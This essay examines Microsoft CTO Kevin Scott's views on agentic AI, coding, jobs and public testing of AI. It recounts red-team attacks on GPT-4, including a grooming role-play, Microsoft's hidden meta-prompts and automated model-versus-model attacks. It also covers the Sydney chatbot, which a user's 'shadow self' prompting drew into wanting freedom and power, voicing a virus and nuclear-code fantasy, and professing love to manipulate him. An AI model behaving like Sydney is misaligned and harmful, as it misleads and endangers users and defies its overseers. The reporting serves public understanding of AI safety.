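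Microsoft's own contribution was NLWeb, an open-source project led by R. V. Guha, who had helped create the web standards RSS and Schema.org. It lets a website answer questions in ordinary language. The software puts the site's existing descriptions of its recipes, products or events into a searchable database, finds the entries closest in meaning to a question, and uses a language model to rank them and write a reply. Each installation also accepts MCP requests, so a cooking site could suggest a nut-free dinner to a visitor or to the visitor's agent. Early users included Tripadvisor and Shopify, on whose board Scott sits.

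Scott argued that open standards would let many developers shape the agentic web instead of a handful of companies. Microsoft has a commercial reason to support them, because it "kind of missed" mobile computing, as he told Sequoia Capital, and would not want a rival to control how agents reach the web.

Within weeks the security researchers Aonan Guan and Lei Wang found a flaw in NLWeb that let outsiders read private files on a server, including the keys to paid AI services. Microsoft fixed it by July and said none of its own products used the affected code. The error was a familiar one, and it showed that an open standard for agents still depends on ordinary web security.

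Nadella's keynote at Build 2026 was about AI that acts for users without direct supervision, according to Tom's Guide's *Biggest Microsoft Build 2026 announcements*. Microsoft introduced Scout, the first in a category of always-on background agents it called "Autopilots" (HubSite 365, *Microsoft Build 2026*, 2026). GitHub had rejected almost the same name five years earlier because it thought the name would overpromise. Nadella also wanted companies to give agents identities and treat them more like employees (Okemwa, *You need to give them identities*, 2026).

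Scott was more guarded in a talk on 1 June, the evening before the conference opened, calling autonomy "a little bit of a pipe dream" because there would always be human oversight. He said in remarks Microsoft published that people had to be able to trust that an agent was working correctly and in line with their interests.

"Assistive" still describes part of what Microsoft sells, but the word now covers much more. In 2021 a programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion, whereas a person using an Autopilot sets permissions and checks results while the agent does the steps in between. In *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, Nadella and Suleyman wrote of multi-step tasks with "clear user control points", which keep some human control, but they do not say how often people use them. Scott himself had sometimes wanted more than assistance. In May 2024 he hoped that within two to three years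 a model could "synthesize a Kevin Scott" and do his job, according to Every's *Microsoft’s CTO on How to Build Enduring Businesses in the AI Era*. He was talking about relief from annoying tasks and may have been joking, but a model that did his job would be replacing him rather than assisting him.

Some customers are resisting the shift. In *Microsoft 2.5*, Foley (2026) interviewed the head of Windows, Pavan Davuluri, about the backlash to his November 2025 post describing Windows as an "agentic OS". Davuluri is still rebuilding Windows so that agents can work on it alongside people, but has also committed to making it more reliable.

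### Scott's role and Microsoft's own models

Other executives run most of these products. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and Inflection, joined Microsoft in March 2024 to lead the consumer Copilot, Bing and the Edge browser. Microsoft (2024) said that Scott would remain responsible for overall AI strategy, including system architecture and partnerships. A year later Scott said that he also managed Microsoft Research. Jay Parikh took charge of a new group for AI platforms and developer tools in January 2025, and LinkedIn's Ryan Roslansky also took charge of Office that June, according to a timeline by the consultancy SAMexpert.

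In March 2026 Nadella put the consumer and business versions of Copilot under Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive, and Suleyman moved to building in-house models. GeekWire described the change as a new attempt to gain traction while the industry moved from chatbots to agents. Roslansky and Peter Lee, the former head of Microsoft Research, have since announced that they are leaving (Stiffler, 2026, *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*).

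Microsoft was building large models before Suleyman's group existed. In February 2020 it announced Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters, more than any language model published before it. Scott promoted the Turing models as part of AI at Scale, a programme to use large models across Bing, Office and other products. In 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia trained a successor with 530 billion parameters, but Microsoft built its best-known AI products on OpenAI's models.

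In May 2024, after reports that Suleyman was overseeing a large new model called MAI-1, Scott wrote on LinkedIn that Microsoft had built its own models for years and would keep building supercomputers for OpenAI. Microsoft presented seven MAI models at Build 2026 and gave Anthropic's Claude a prominent place beside them, according to Futurum Group's *Microsoft Build 2026*. Scott has probably influenced the MAI models through infrastructure and strategy, because Suleyman leads the teams that train them.

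### Forecasts about programming

In the March 2025 interview, 20VC's host Harry Stebbings asked Scott how much new code AI would generate in five years. Scott answered 95%, and expected people to write very little line by line. But TechSpot quotes him as adding that "authorship is still going to be human".

He compared the change to Xcode, Apple's tool for making iPhone apps. A developer drags buttons onto a screen and Xcode generates the code behind them, but a good programmer can still inspect that code when something breaks. The comparison is imperfect because Xcode follows fixed rules, so developers seldom need to check what it generates. A language model can misunderstand a request and produce faulty code that looks right, so somebody has to read or test it. By February 2026, checking code had already become a bottleneck as agents wrote more of it, according to Quartr's *Microsoft (MSFT)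 Cisco AI Summit 2026 summary* (2026).

The 95% figure now looks reasonable, even cautious. A month after Scott gave it, Nadella estimated that software had written 20 to 30% of the code in Microsoft's repositories. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. In September 2026, a Microsoft engineer said that typing code was "absolutely over", though he did not think engineers were becoming unnecessary (TechSpot, *Microsoft engineer says 'typing code is absolutely over'*, 2026).

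Microsoft did not lead this change, despite GitHub Copilot's long head start. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had caught Microsoft off guard, and that Nadella said the traditional code editor had faded within six months of its arrival. This sits awkwardly with Scott's caution about autonomy, because many programmers preferred a tool that did more by itself.

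Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, estimated that agents could handle 50% of software engineering tasks by 2025 and 90% by 2028, according to Sequoia Capital's *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Building Copilot*. This forecast is harder to meet than one about lines of code, because a task also includes working out what to build and making it run, so the growing share of AI-written code cannot confirm it by itself.

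Scott also predicted that small teams would take on much larger projects, and thought ten excellent engineers with powerful tools could do a great deal. In June 2026 he warned that more output does not necessarily mean more value. He could build a prototype from scratch with an agent, but most company software has to fit existing systems and rules, and that work is slower.

### *Reprogramming the American Dream* and jobs

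In his 2020 book, written with Greg Shaw, Scott argued that AI could bring work and wealth to rural towns if the country chose to use it that way. He was responding to two common stories about AI, one in which machines destroy the jobs of workers in the American heartland and another in which they make urban professionals more productive.

He took examples from people he knew in Virginia. A friend at a small shop that makes precision plastic parts for theme parks could use AI to help manufacture them. Such automation narrows the advantage of factories with cheap labour, so a small American firm can compete for work that would otherwise go abroad. Another friend ran a nursing home, where AI could deal with Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, and leave staff more time for residents.

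In the book, Scott proposed a large role for government. He wanted public investment in AI modelled on the Apollo space programme, with goals such as better and cheaper health care. He also called for rural broadband and for schools and colleges to prepare people to work with AI. Health care may be his strongest example, because a machine that diagnoses patients need not take anyone's job where doctors are scarce. He told 20VC in 2025 that the best models were probably already better at diagnosis than the average general practitioner.

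Scott uses farming as a precedent for AI's effect on employment in general. About 70% of Americans once worked in agriculture and 1.2% do now, yet the country does not have millions of unemployed farmers, because people moved into other jobs, such as truck driving and accounting. But that change took well over a century, and many families left farming when the children chose other work. AI may change jobs in less time than it takes one generation to retire, and unlike tractors, it may also learn to do the new jobs.

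Scott's home region is also a warning. Its furniture and textile factories moved overseas while he was growing up, and job growth elsewhere did not replace what those towns lost. He blames the belief that outsourcing was inevitable more than he blames the technology. The region's experience supports his call for deliberate policy, but it makes the farming example less reassuring.

Recent data show a similar pattern of fewer people entering an occupation. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2025) found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of helping people do it. This is good evidence that Scott's distinction matters and that employers are already using AI as a substitute for workers.

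Mass unemployment has not followed. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026. Okemwa (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* that Suleyman has retreated from his prediction that AI would soon replace white-collar workers, and now expects it to take over mundane tasks.

Even if most people keep their jobs, the gains may go mainly to the owners of AI and the companies that use it. Scott conceded to Sequoia Capital that technology can increase output without everyone benefiting equally. He argued in Capgemini's *Turning scarcity into abundance* that companies that replace staff only to cut costs, without reinvesting the savings in people, are "unlikely" to win. He expected markets to reward investment in people over time. But a company can profit for years by hiring fewer beginners, because it bears little of the cost if the whole industry later runs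 short of experienced staff.

Microsoft now faces this problem itself. In the November 2026 interview that Constantin reported, Nadella had to explain voluntary exit offers to staff and the slowdown in junior hiring. A month earlier, *What will new developers do when AI writes the code?* (Jaloza, 2026) described a joint effort by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University to train junior developers to become senior engineers. Scott expects human experts to find the faults in AI-written code, so his own forecast requires such engineers and somewhere for them to learn that skill.

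## Safety, public release and regulation

Scott thinks ordinary users help make AI safe. "You have to experiment in public," he said in 2023, because developers who try to find every answer by themselves will miss some. People ask a chatbot things that no tester thought of, and they learn what a tool is bad at mainly by using it. GitHub's staff had noticed that Copilot users got better with practice at judging when to trust it.

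Scott and OpenAI therefore chose to release imperfect products slowly but steadily, beginning with dull uses such as word processing, and to be open about their faults. The strongest argument for this is that if a laboratory keeps its models private until they seem finished, outsiders will still find the faults, but later, when the system is more powerful and nobody has had practice with it.

Public release was the last step of this method, and months of private testing came before it.

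### Microsoft's safeguards for GPT-4

Microsoft set up a Responsible AI division in 2019, and eventually nearly 350 programmers, lawyers and policy specialists worked on responsible AI there and in other units. The division received one of the company's first copies of GPT-4, and its red team tried to make the model give bomb-making instructions, plan a bank robbery and write poems praising Stalin. One tester told it to play a sexual predator grooming a twelve-year-old. It played the role so well that Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI engineering, ordered new safeguards. These were hard to build because a good parent's question about sex education can differ from a dangerous question by only a few words.

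One safeguard was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training technique that OpenAI pioneered. Hundreds of workers asked the model questions and picked the better of its two answers to each. After hundreds of thousands of these choices, the model had learned general habits, such as answering cautiously when a question involved both children and sex.

Raters can't think of every question, so Microsoft also added to each request hidden instructions in plain English, which it calls meta-prompts. One told the model to stop responding if a user asked about explicit sexual activity. Another allowed the model to give advice but discouraged it from explaining how to manipulate people. A single request could include hundreds of meta-prompts.

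Microsoft then automated the attacks. It ran copies of GPT-4 on hundreds of computers and had them try to provoke one another into producing something objectionable, over millions of exchanges each. Whenever one succeeded, engineers adjusted the instructions and began again.

Microsoft released the Office Copilots only to large companies in the spring of 2023, then to more customers that November. The Copilots could show a user two replies to choose between, so customers continued the raters' work. The designers also remembered two earlier failures, Clippy and Tay. Clippy, the cartoon paper clip in Office, had irritated nearly everyone, and Tay, a 2016 chatbot modelled on a teenage girl, had posted racist messages on Twitter within hours of its release. The designers concluded that a program with a human manner looks stupid or malicious when it makes a mistake, so they gave the Office Copilots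 abstract icons and frequent warnings.

Models that cross agreed capability thresholds also need approval before release from the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI run jointly. The companies created the board's review process in 2021, and Microsoft says the board reviewed GPT-4. In its response to the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) says it separately reviews each product built on a model. Scott defends the philosophy behind this system and also helps run it. According to the same response, he co-chairs Microsoft's Responsible AI Council with Brad Smith, the company's president.

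### The DALL-E 2 test

During the pandemic, Scott and Bird were testing DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. When users requested pictures related to covid-19, it often produced images of empty shop shelves. Some employees worried that these images would feed fears of economic collapse and wanted a safeguard. Others thought the worry was silly. Scott and Bird released the tool to a limited number of people, watched social media, asked users what they thought, and concluded that no safeguard was needed.

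Waiting was reasonable here, because a picture of an empty shelf does little damage and Microsoft could have added a safeguard later if people had objected. But relying on complaints could reveal only harms that people noticed and connected to the image generator, such as an offensive picture. Someone who became slightly more anxious about the economy would be unlikely to trace it to the generator.

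Bird ordered safeguards at Microsoft as soon as the red team reported the grooming role-play, without waiting for public reaction. Public testing therefore depends on somebody judging beforehand how bad a fault could be, even though Scott argues for it on the grounds that developers' foresight is poor.

### Sydney

Microsoft launched its new Bing search engine, with a chatbot built on an early version of GPT-4, on 7 February 2023. "A race starts today," Nadella said at the launch, referring to Google. In an interview after the event, which Thompson published as *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*, Altman said that OpenAI needed data from Microsoft's products to improve its models. Scott said that gaining search share would be "just great for Microsoft", even if chat earned less from advertising than ordinary search. The release was both a safety experiment and a way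 to compete with Google, and the competition gave Microsoft a reason to hurry.

A week later a *New York Times* columnist spent two hours with the chatbot. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) describes introducing Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the personality that people repress, and urging the chatbot to answer as its own shadow self, without a filter. It said it wanted to be free of the Bing team, to be powerful and to be alive. When he pressed further, it described a fantasy of engineering a virus and stealing nuclear access codes. A safety filter deleted that reply just after it appeared. Later the chatbot gave its name as Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it, said it loved Roose and insisted that he was unhappily married. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice and then returned to the subject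 of love.

The transcript also shows how weak hidden instructions can be. In one meta-prompt, Microsoft told its model not to reveal its rules because they were "confidential and permanent". Sydney used the same phrase when Roose asked to see the rules, but they were already circulating online.

Scott spoke to Roose the next day. He called the conversation "part of the learning process" and said he was glad it was happening in the open, since such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He didn't know why the chatbot had declared its love, but suggested that the length and range of the conversation had contributed. Most people's chats were shorter and more focused, he said, and the longer someone leads a model away from reality, the further it drifts. He said Microsoft might try limiting the length of conversations.

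Microsoft soon limited the length of Bing conversations. It allowed five turns in each, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, and also capped the number of turns per day. Neowin's *Microsoft was reportedly warned about putting GPT-4 in Bing Chat too early* notes that it later relaxed the limits. The cap was crude, but it followed directly from Scott's diagnosis, and Microsoft could apply it to every user at once.

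Scott's account of the cause has some outside support. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, argued that the chatbot behaved in a way that machine-learning engineers would expect but most other people would not. But this makes it harder to accept that laboratory testing could not have found the problem. If engineers could have predicted that a long, leading conversation would end badly, a tester could have held one, and Microsoft already had the means to run millions of exchanges between machines.

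GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) reports that many testers besides Roose had strange exchanges with Bing, and that the chatbot compared a technology reporter named O'Brien to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. The length of Roose's conversation may explain his case, but several people had found the fault within days of the launch.

Microsoft's own first review of the launch was more positive. Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior* reports that 71% of the feedback on Bing's summarized answers was positive, though Microsoft admitted that the chatbot could turn aggressive or get stuck in loops. An approval rate is useful for judging search results but not very useful for assessing rare, alarming conversations, because a handful of them barely changes the rate.

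### The earlier test in India

Users in India had reported much the same behaviour months earlier. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* describes a 2022 post on a Microsoft forum from someone the chatbot had called "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. A customer service representative replied that she wasn't sure she understood the post and asked whether it was about Bing.

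Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, said after the American launch that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his team had missed some cases. Microsoft said it had been testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India since late 2020 and had applied what it learned to the new Bing.

In June 2024, Roose (2024) reported Daniel Kokotajlo's account of the test. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the chatbot's strange behaviour. A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft withdrew the denial. Shaw said that Bing had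 run a small test that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later.

So the board set up to examine powerful models before release did not examine this one until people were already using it. Altman briefed OpenAI's directors for hours without mentioning the Indian test, and one of them, Tasha McCauley, heard of it only when an employee took her aside after a meeting. Neither Roose's report nor Semafor's connects Scott with the decision. As co-chair of the Responsible AI Council, he shares responsibility for how Microsoft governs its releases, but that is not evidence that he knew about this one.

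OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about the American launch. The *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI expected "inaccurate or bizarre" answers from the unfinished model, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. Scott had told Thompson that the two companies worked together more smoothly on Bing than on GitHub Copilot, which could be true even if they disagreed about the launch date.

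The Indian complaints support half of Scott's theory. Outsiders found the fault, as he says they will, and described it clearly. But Microsoft did not read their complaints, launched the product in the United States and learned of the problem from newspapers. After the publicity, it corrected the fault quickly. Public testing detected the fault but failed as a safety method, because no one responsible for the release was paying attention to the complaints.

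### Extinction risk and science fiction

On 30 May 2023, three months after the Sydney episode, Scott joined other technology executives and many scientists in signing the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Its page lists him as "Kevin Scott, CTO, Microsoft". Gates, Altman, Murati and Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, also signed. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that neither Musk nor anyone from Meta had signed.

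Yet by the end of that year Scott was complaining that discussion of AI had strangely focused on science-fiction scenarios in which computers destroy humanity. He thought it neglected what AI could do for people who know what they want from a computer but can't program one.

Someone can think, without formal contradiction, that governments should work on a catastrophic risk and that newspapers give it too much of their attention. The statement doesn't estimate how likely extinction is or oppose releasing current models, so a person who put the risk at 1% could sign it in good faith.

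The statement is harder to reconcile with experimenting in public. Nobody studies pandemics by releasing a pathogen. Scott's method suits faults that a company can notice and repair, and extinction by definition cannot be repaired. He could answer that people prepare for strong systems through public experience with weak ones. That answer is consistent, but it requires someone to recognise when a system has become too dangerous to learn from in this way. The joint board's capability thresholds are meant to settle that, but in India the model reached users before the board had reviewed it.

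### Pauses and legal limits

In March 2023 thousands of people, including Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter calling for a pause in training advanced models. Many in Silicon Valley took it as a rebuke to Microsoft and OpenAI. Scott respected the signatories' concerns up to a point, but he had a different idea of caution. "Real optimism means sometimes moving slowly," he said that year, and he thought the spread of AI through daily life should take time.

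Scott was talking about how quickly people adopt products, while the letter was about how quickly laboratories make models more capable. Microsoft could follow his advice fully, introducing each copilot to a few customers at a time, and still build ever larger supercomputers for the next model. Introducing products slowly gives users time to adjust, but it doesn't give researchers more time to make the next model safe.

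Microsoft's official position on regulation comes mainly from Smith, who wrote in early 2023 that technologies like AI "require new rules of the road". The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* noted that the bot had launched before clear rules existed, but suggested that the launch might get them written sooner. It also gave a version of Scott's argument that large models may benefit society only if developers build them together with society. Scott's proposals for government in his 2020 book were about public investment, broadband and schooling, so they don't show which limits on models he would accept.

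Semafor quotes the ethics consultant Reid Blackman, who thought new laws were the only sensible course. He called expecting companies to make large financial sacrifices that no law requires "a hopeless strategy at scale". The Bing launch is a fair example of the pressure he meant. Microsoft had principles, a review board and a warning from its partner, but it still released the chatbot while it had a rare chance to embarrass Google.

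### Testing on people who did not agree to it

Many critics thought Bing should have stayed in the laboratory longer. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recommended that developers keep planned products in the laboratory until they have fully tested them and made them safe, and that companies withdraw products whose risks they can't thoroughly reduce. It quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, making Scott's case more plainly: "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab."

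Mehdi is right about perfection, and nobody yet knows how to certify a chatbot as fully tested. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, said in her deposition for the Musk trial that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry" (Lopatto, 2026). Toner thought the safety board's methods had become only "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If laboratory tests are this immature, a rule requiring complete testing would in effect forbid release. But it also means that a company releasing a model doesn't know what it is exposing people to.

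Releasing a chatbot to the public also raises the problem of consent. The Americans who tried Bing in its first weeks had joined a waiting list for a preview, so they had some idea that it was unfinished. Microsoft did not at first disclose that it had tested the chatbot in India. Some of the people at risk never use the product and have not agreed to the risk, such as a child whom a predator approaches with a chatbot's help. Bird's decision to block that use before launch suggests that Microsoft recognized this problem, at least for the worst cases.

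Scott's best reply is that releasing modest products lets a company learn while its mistakes do little harm. Sydney could write about hacking computers but had no ability to do it. Most of the people it unsettled were adults who knew they were testing software, and Microsoft restricted it within the month. If Microsoft had waited for a stronger model, the first public surprise might have been worse.

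This reply works best for faults that users notice. Sydney's were easy to catch because its behavior was so strange. After talking to Sydney, Roose worried less about factual errors than about a model learning to persuade people to do harmful things. If a chatbot did this smoothly, users might rate it highly and not report a problem.

The reply also assumes that the systems only produce text, but by 2026 Microsoft was selling agents that take actions. Scott expects people to keep overseeing them. But while a person can reject a chatbot's answer before it has any effect, an agent may have deleted a file or sent a message by the time anyone checks.

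By September 2026, some people inside the leading laboratories wanted to slow AI development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Hubinger said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to achieve this for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Scott's method assumes that developers can correct a system after its faults appear, but Hubinger worries about systems for which that may no longer be possible.
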